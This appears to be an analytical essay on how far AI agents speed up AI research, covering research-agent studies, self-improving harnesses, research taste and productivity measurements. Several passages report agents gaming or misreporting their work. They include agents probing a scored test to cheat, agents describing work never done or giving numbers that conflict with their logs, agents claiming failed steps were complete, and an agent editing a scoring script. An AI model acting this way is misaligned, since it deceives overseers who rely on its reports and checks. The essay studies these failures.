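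Research code has no such reference. A researcher tries a new kind of layer, looks at the results, decides the model needs a different mixture of data, and asks for a change nobody anticipated when writing the code. These requests resemble the feature and upgrade tasks, where agents did worst, but they come without a published standard or an official test suite. Even small, well-defined jobs are hard to describe exactly. Zeng and colleagues cite a review in which OpenAI's annotators judged that 38.3% of a sample of ordinary bug-fixing tasks had unclear descriptions.

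Instructions for ordinary office work have similar gaps. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A developer can instead check each step and send failures back before making the next request. If agents passed 70% of steps that started from sound code, and a retry were as likely to succeed as a first try, eight steps would take about eleven attempts. This estimate is optimistic because an agent that fails a hard step once will often fail it again, and because it assumes the developer notices every failure. In *Multi-step SWE*, 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete, with no shortcomings named, had failed. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figure was 26%, so about a quarter of the steps accepted by a developer who trusted such reports would be faulty.

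Agents will therefore probably take over the rebuilding of existing infrastructure well before they can maintain research code on their own. A team could narrow the gap by turning each new research decision into a precise test, but writing the test would add time to every design-test cycle.

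## Research problems without a ready-made test, and agents that improve themselves

Some research decisions are hard to turn into a precise test, because part of the work is finding out what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two problems of this kind. Each came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the results. People who had spent months on the same problems graded the agents' work.

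### Six days on an open question

One problem was to find out how the personas of language models, the characters they take on, are structured and how well a developer can control them. The other was to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should identify new data that differ from the data a model has worked with, because the model's predictions may then be unreliable.

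Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, credit for renting chips, and full access to a computer and the web. It could also start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Nobody hinted at a promising approach. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to repair the harness, add the sixth day after the agents had submitted weak drafts, and ask for more readable text.

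The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, got crashing machines working again and compiled complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 points out of 6 and the detector paper 1. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong later, when they interpreted their first results. The detector agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, based largely on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one grader, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods. Once one of them produced some positive results, it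 ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours.

The agents got feedback from their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a signal for training models to do research. They cannot tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and it may reject everything.

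They repeated the detector problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with much the same outcome. This agent did find real data containing a shift, but it used up its $3,000 in little more than two days and spent most of it before testing any idea on a larger scale.

Two problems are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already solved the problems in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

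They are cautious about what their results imply for acceleration, because AI development might speed up a great deal even if no agent completes an open-ended project. They also do not know how much of the work at leading companies consists of such projects. A researcher who chooses the direction each morning and leaves the engineering to agents would avoid many of the failures seen in the study.

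Newer agents have also struggled, even when they knew the conditions for success in advance. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished research directions from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, with a list of conditions for each. Each of nine agents wrote a paper on every direction, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with its logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check most often, with 11 of its 15 papers, but it also marked the papers.

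Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every case. Lee and colleagues used problems from fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, so the comparison with AI research is only indirect.

### An open problem with a score

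Agents did far better on an open problem that came with a score, in an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The problem is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small, weak model stands in for the people. It labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. If the stronger model copies the mistakes, it ends up no better than the weak one. The aim is to find a training method that brings the stronger model close to what it could have achieved with correct labels.

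The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the accuracy of the weak teacher, C is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy after training with the new method, which uses only the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4% scores 0.97.

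*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on a task of picking the better of two chat answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 in five days. They proposed their own methods, trained the models, and shared findings and code with one another. In total, the agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

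People still chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. These directions were vague, but without them the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Giving the agents a detailed workflow made the results worse, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before a large one.

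The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could change its answer to a single test question, resubmit, and work out the correct answer from whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Anthropic disqualified these entries. But the agents that didn't cheat could also submit without limit, so they had in effect practised on the test.

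The results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter twice what people had achieved. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at programming. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so Anthropic may never have tested the best method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the gain was small partly because they used a simple way of extracting the model's preferences. They also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had, a problem that also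 affects the tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun.

The contrast with the personas and detector papers suggests that a score can replace much of a researcher's judgement. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents found out right away whether a method had helped. Agents without a score gave up too early or kept refining a failed idea. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of agents and whether they had to write a paper. A better test would give agents the same problem twice, once with a score and once without.

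### Choosing the next step

Deciding what to try next falls between solving a scored problem and running a whole research project. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice of direction led the work off course for a while. Various Claude models then saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

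The judge preferred the proposal of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, or in about 66 moments. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%, or about 83 moments. All the models faced the same moments, so the improvement is more informative than either percentage.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so the percentages do not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

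These two results allow a rough estimate. Suppose every decision belongs to one of the two groups, and Mythos Preview's proposal is better 64% of the time in the group where the person went wrong and 20% of the time in the other. The model would then beat the person on more than half of all decisions only if the person went wrong in over two-thirds of them (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Anthropic's researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. A model can still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise which suggestions to follow.

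### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Agents can also work on the code of agents, including their own. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so later systems test their changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and scores them on programming benchmarks, using programming skill as a proxy for skill at improving agents.

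*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead scores agents on AI research tasks. Its system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and repeats these steps.

1. An outer agent running Claude Opus 4.7 looks at earlier versions of a research agent and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best version so far.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks using a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. The agent sees a public score for each solution it tries, and must stop when it has spent a fixed amount of money.
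3. It submits one solution for each task, and the system scores these on data the agent has never seen.
4. If the average hidden score is higher than the best so far, the new version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

A rewrite can change how the agent searches, what it keeps in its prompts, how it records failures and which solution it submits, but not the underlying model, the budget or the rule for accepting a new version. Every version gets the same budget, so none can raise its grade just by spending more.

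In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The best of 99 noisy grades will be partly luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also tried the final version on four outside benchmarks. That version matched or beat the commercial agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which had not been among the tasks.

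An experienced engineer might have made many of the accepted changes. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final version chooses among five strategies and regularly tries a different one on the best solution. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for further attempts. Another change repaired a task's scoring script, which had crashed whenever any test case failed. This repair was harmless, but an agent that can edit a scoring script could also make it more lenient.

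The grade rose by about a tenth. A higher score for the same money is a gain in research efficiency, as Srikanth and colleagues argue, but it doesn't show that research became a tenth faster. To estimate acceleration, a forecaster would need to know how much less the improved agent would have to spend to reach the old score.

The gains showed some signs of levelling off. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 50 steps and two in the next 50. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues started six more runs from the step-47 version, and after 50 steps the grades in those runs averaged about 0.78, almost the same as in the original run. One would expect such a limit when the underlying model stays the same, because a better harness can only make fuller use of what the model can do. But the grades are noisy,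 and one long run and six shorter ones are too few to establish where the limit lies.

Self-improvement speeds itself up only if an improved agent is also better at making further improvements. The main run did not test this, because Weco's commercial agent wrote all the rewrites. In the six extra runs, the step-47 version did the rewriting in three and the commercial agent in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 version and 0.782 with the commercial agent, so three runs each gave no sign that the improved agent was better at rewriting. It seemed to reach that level in fewer steps, about 20 instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider this inconclusive too.

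Kirgis and colleagues had less success when they asked an agent to improve a harness without a benchmark. After their pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and told it to prevent the failures they had seen. It made broad changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to solve the main problems. As with the supervision problem, agents did well at improving an agent when they could measure each attempt.

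### Is research taste a separate barrier?

If agents can do the engineering and optimize for any score they are given, the remaining skill is choosing what to work on and when to stop. Some researchers expect this skill to improve with the models like any other, while others think it may need something that current training methods do not provide.

Anthropic leans towards the first view. It notes that models were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny and later became good at it, and it sees the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that research judgement is improving in the same way. It also says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. On the supervision problem, trying many ideas may have made up for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues consider it debatable whether researchers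 need taste or just diverse ideas, because an elegant method may do worse than a plain one.

Yet Anthropic concedes that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although they were among the strongest models on general tests, which suggests that this judgement doesn't simply improve with general ability. However, the margin of error is about ten points for each model, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

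*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested separately how well models propose experiments and how well they choose among them. Six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, which other agents then tried to run. About three in five of the larger four models' experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models. The ability to propose good experiments, which is one part of research taste, therefore seems to improve with the model. But the models were not clearly able to tell which of their experiments were best. The experiment a model preferred was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, and taking the one it had written down first worked about as well as using its preference. AI models made all the judgements of value, so human researchers might rank the experiments differently.

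Models also seem better at finding a promising area than at working out what to do there. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled, which suggests that the models were generally not finding good ideas that people had missed. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that also chose their own questions, and AI reviewers rated the resulting papers low on novelty.

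Research taste looks more like a skill that improves slowly than a fixed barrier. Models have become better at proposing experiments and next steps, but there is little sign so far that they have become good at ranking them. A plausible reason is that they get little practice at ranking, because feedback on a research direction comes slowly and even experts often disagree about its value.

How much this weakness delays progress depends on the cost of an experiment. Suppose that one idea in twenty is good, and that a researcher with taste picks a good one one time in five. An agent choosing at random would need twenty attempts on average, and the researcher five. Kanke's experiments cost about $3 each, so the agent would spend $60 instead of $15, a difference that would hardly matter. If each attempt were a training run costing $1 million, poor taste would add $15 million to the bill and probably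 months to the work. Companies seem to have divided the work accordingly. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI developers in early 2026, which found no sign that any of them left its research agenda or budget to agents.

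## How much faster programmers and AI researchers work

If people keep choosing the research direction while agents do most of the engineering, each person should get more done. This uplift is hard to measure from the agents' output, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without them. A randomised trial provides that comparison, and METR ran one in the first half of 2025.

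### METR's randomised trial

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour to do work from their own to-do lists. The developers broke large projects into tasks of an hour or two and estimated how long each of the 246 tasks would take with and without AI. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI, through tools such as Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Because the choice was random, the tasks in the two groups should have been equally hard on average.

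In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts and developers had predicted beforehand that AI would save 24% to 40% of the time, and the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview with one of the trial's authors.

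The slowdown is less surprising given how well these developers knew their projects. When an assistant knows the code no better than an outside contractor, explaining a task to it and checking the result can easily take a maintainer longer than doing the task alone.

The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers, because the trial used models from about the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was an hour and a half. The developers' mistaken belief matters more today, because much of the later evidence on uplift comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

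### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI could have made no difference in either group.

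By then, many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some declined to take part in the trial for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

This can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 10% less with AI, and one task that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the trial would show a saving of 10%, from 18 hours to 16.2. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the time from 38 hours to 18.2, making the developer more than twice as fast.

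Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on long tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off people who would have found working without AI tedious. For these reasons, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup for these developers. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the error. In METR's data, AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten a lot, compared with 6% across the whole sample, so leaving out more such tasks would lower the average.

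The problem may also have affected the first trial, since one participant has described holding back daunting and open-ended tasks. Agents have also made it harder to measure how long each task takes. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else until it finishes has no obvious way to divide that time between the two tasks.

METR has proposed running shorter, better-paid trials or giving everyone the same tasks. Either change would reduce the bias, but people who have stopped writing code by hand may get worse at it, so comparisons with unaided work will become less informative each year.

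### Speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked, in three different wordings, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4× and 2×.

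AI can speed up people's work much more than it raises the value of that work, because it changes what they choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. The other 90% of the week goes at the old speed, so the average speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But if the website is worth no more than whatever else the academic would have done in those four hours, AI has not raised the value of the week's work. Value is the more relevant measure for AI development, since a company gains nothing from work that does not help it build better models or sell them.

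METR expected an even wider gap between the two answers, and it suspects that the value figures are also too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10× on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents were also not a representative sample, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

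The median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3× for March 2025, estimated 2× for March 2026 and expected 2.5× for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same months as the remembered 1.3× gain. The two groups did different work, but the discrepancy is another reason to think the later figures are somewhat inflated. The upward trend is more believable than the individual values, because even the distorted results of METR's second trial were more favourable to AI than those of the first.

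### Anthropic's records

Neither the trials nor the survey covered the staff of the leading AI companies, whose productivity matters most here. Anthropic has published several figures about its own staff, and each measures something different.

The company puts Claude's share of its merged code at over 80% in May 2026. It considers this figure conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and because the remainder includes files that other software generates automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Such a share is weak evidence of how much Claude increases productivity. If Claude writes four-fifths of the lines, people may be writing as much as before, with total output five times larger, or total output may be unchanged, with people writing less of it.

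The amount of code per engineer is a more useful measure. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when coding agents arrived. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the measure counts lines regardless of quality. Anthropic also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding the code, but agents can still produce needless lines.

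Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was 4×. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude websites and dashboards that nobody needed, but METR guesses that people who answer such questions think of the tasks they now do and how long those would take by hand. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

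METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how far off such answers could be. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. With the same error, an answer of 4× would correspond to a true figure of 2.7×. There is no particular reason for the error to be the same, and part of it came from inexperience with the tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

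Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for a much lower number in the organisation's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt points out that "4×" could mean several things. Under the strictest definition, Anthropic's uplift is 4× if it would be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but staff who do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought an uplift that large was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone, with low confidence. A company's uplift can be well below 4× on this definition even if its employees would need four times as long to redo last week's work by hand, because without AI they would have chosen different work.

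Anthropic's last figure is Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks, where the engineer cannot specify in advance what the answer will look like. It reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude read each session and counted it as a success only if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. This judge may be too lenient, and the rate also changes when engineers give Claude different problems. But a 50-point rise is hard to explain by these factors alone, and Anthropic's staff have also corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year.

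In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced another measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how much human working time they take up, so that many trivial repairs cannot dominate the figure, but the figure again relies partly on Claude's ratings.

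### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's records mainly cover how much its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. The median researcher was using agents worth more than $600 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day.

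None of these figures measures output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. The figures do show that researchers find agents worth using, although OpenAI's staff do not pay for them.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may well have contributed, since they write the code for experiments and monitor the runs. But OpenAI notes that its compute also grew considerably over the same period. Kwa estimates that compute is currently growing by a factor of three a year. At that rate, a team of constant size could run three times as many experiments of the same size after a year, even without help from AI.

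Records of how often researchers ask colleagues for help are more convincing evidence. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human support channel where the questions have gone instead. Nobody was trying to make these numbers look good, and waiting for a colleague's help does delay research.

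OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to do, design, building, running, analysis and communication. Use grew in every phase between January and August, most visibly in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share. This matches the evidence on research taste, but counting tokens exaggerates the gap between planning and the other phases, because a decision that sets the direction for a month may take only a paragraph to write down.

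People also continued to steer the agents. Over the preceding six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The researcher may still have saved most of a day on such a task, but the saving depends on noticing when the agent has gone wrong, and a researcher who runs four agents at once has to watch all four.

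OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the gain may come from choosing tasks better. By October the agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day.

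Results vary widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A company that needs both kinds of work will move only as fast as the slower one unless it shifts people to the tasks where agents fail.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If this was the most they would give up, a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without, an uplift of 1/0.6, or 1.67×. Adding people helps less than making the same people faster, because a larger team has to coordinate more. The figure would therefore be lower still on Greenblatt's strict definition. The question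 usefully makes people think about what they would lose. The uplift it implies is within the range that METR's respondents gave for value.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate uplift from Anthropic's count of lines of code rather than from people's impressions. Kwa says that the assumptions and conclusion are personal opinions and that others at METR disagree with them.

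The calculation uses a production function, a formula that economists use to relate what workers put in to what they get out. In the simplest common version, called Cobb-Douglas,

Y = N^β × Q^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, N is the amount of code, and Q is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. β is the share of working time that went into code before AI. Suppose that code output grows by a factor M while the rest stays the same. The old output cancels, and the uplift is

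U = M^β

If researchers used to spend half their time on code, then β is 0.5, and eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83×. The remaining work limits the gain, but in this model more code always raises output, by 41% for each doubling.

Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time on code, the same formula would give 1.87×.

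A strict-bottleneck model gives a different answer because it assumes that each research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If agents could write all the code instantly, a researcher who had spent half their time coding would have twice as much time for other work and could finish twice as many results. Uplift therefore stops at 2×, as in Amdahl's law, and the researcher has no use for more than twice as much code as before.

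An eightfold increase would then be impossible for researchers who write only the code they need. Kwa takes this as evidence against the strict bottleneck. But the bottleneck could also be real, in which case researchers have a use for only two of the eight units of code they produce, and the rest is surplus.

Most plausible cases lie between these extremes. Kwa uses a more general formula with a parameter σ for how easily code can replace other work. The formula reduces to the strict bottleneck at σ = 0 and to Cobb-Douglas at σ = 1. For each value of σ, one can calculate how much faster coding must have become, and how researchers must now divide their time, if they produce eight times as much code.

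| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eightfold output impossible | | at most 2× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The estimated uplift hardly changes from σ = 0.5 to σ = 3. If code is a poor substitute for other work (low σ), researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding, so agents must have made coding extremely fast for them to still produce eight times as much code. The time they saved then raises their other output. If code is a good substitute (high σ), they spend nearly all day on it and need a much smaller speedup to produce the same amount. The estimates agree partly by luck, because they lie closest together when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight. Anthropic could narrow the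 range by publishing how much of their time its researchers now spend on code.

The table counts every line of code as worth as much as the lines people used to write. Kwa therefore tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, such as the code for a large experiment. With reasonable shares of each, the uplift fell to between 2.3× and 2.7×.

### Code that is cheap because it matters less

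AI agents may write more lines of code than people to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code would then give an uplift of roughly 1.8× to 2.1×. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth from 2.5 to 8 times the old output, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the 2.5 level and later models do not seem much wordier.

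That other cause could be code of little use, which is harder to rule out. As agents get cheaper and better, people ask for more things they would never have built by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and a complete redesign of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Redwood Research made the general point in October 2025. It estimated that engineers might be less than twice as productive even where AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people generate a lot of code of very low value.

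The same growth is visible outside the AI companies. According to Anthropic, programmers sent about a billion changes to the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were sending 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software produced has probably not grown fourteenfold.

The production functions allow for some of this, since each further line of code adds less than the one before. But they assume that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt this, because its developers kept using tools that slowed them down while believing the tools sped them up. Researchers may also spend too much time writing code with agents because it can be fun. And Anthropic sells software, so some of the extra code presumably went into products that earn money without making the next model better.

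One of Kwa's colleagues at METR put rough numbers on the objection. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold. With half the time spent on code, the uplift would be about 1.6×, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess and the figure implied by OpenAI's survey. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5× for coding agents alone, and any help AI gives with other work would add to it.

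The evidence supports the lower of these two numbers for early 2026, since several independent methods give estimates near it, although most of them rely on people's impressions. The uplift is probably higher by late 2026, because success rates on longer tasks have risen quickly. A developer could settle part of the dispute with little effort by having agents remove every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then comparing what remains.

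### Why uplift is not acceleration

Even an uplift of 2.5× would not make AI capabilities improve 2.5 times as fast. The extra code has to be reviewed, somebody has to decide what it is for, and much of it is useless until an experiment has run.

If an engineer spends an hour a day reading colleagues' code and everyone on the team starts writing eight times as much, reading it all at the same speed takes the whole workday. When reviewers cannot keep up, a company has to merge code more slowly or accept more mistakes, and a mistake in training code can waste weeks of compute. Anthropic has run into this problem and now has Claude check every proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a test on older code, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website claude.ai. That is useful because experienced engineers had missed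 those bugs, but someone else would still have to find the other two-thirds.

Judgement also becomes scarcer. Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and projects, far more than it can pursue. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that was more than an isolated case, the shortage of judgement is already easing.

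Of the limits on how fast AI researchers work, compute is the one that more code does least to remove. An incident at OpenAI shows how high demand for compute is. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of processors assigned to Astra in one class of training work fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the decline. A company with that many experiments waiting for chips cannot run them sooner by having agents write code for more experiments.

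Greenblatt has proposed a rough conversion from uplift to acceleration that takes compute into account. Software progress depends on both labour and the compute for experiments, approximately as

R = U^0.55 × C^0.45

where R is the rate of software progress, U is the uplift and C is the growth in experimental compute, all relative to a world without AI assistance. AI assistance adds no chips, so C is 1. Greenblatt also attributes about two-thirds of all AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. The acceleration is therefore

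A = ⅔R + ⅓

| Researcher uplift | Rate of software progress | Acceleration of AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 2.83× (Kwa's Cobb-Douglas result) | 1.77× | 1.51× |
| 4× (median answer at Anthropic) | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| 5.3× | 2.50× | 2.00× |

By this estimate, an uplift of 1.55× lets a company do in ten months what would otherwise take a year. The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those values an uplift of 4× would give an acceleration of between 1.3× and 2.1×.

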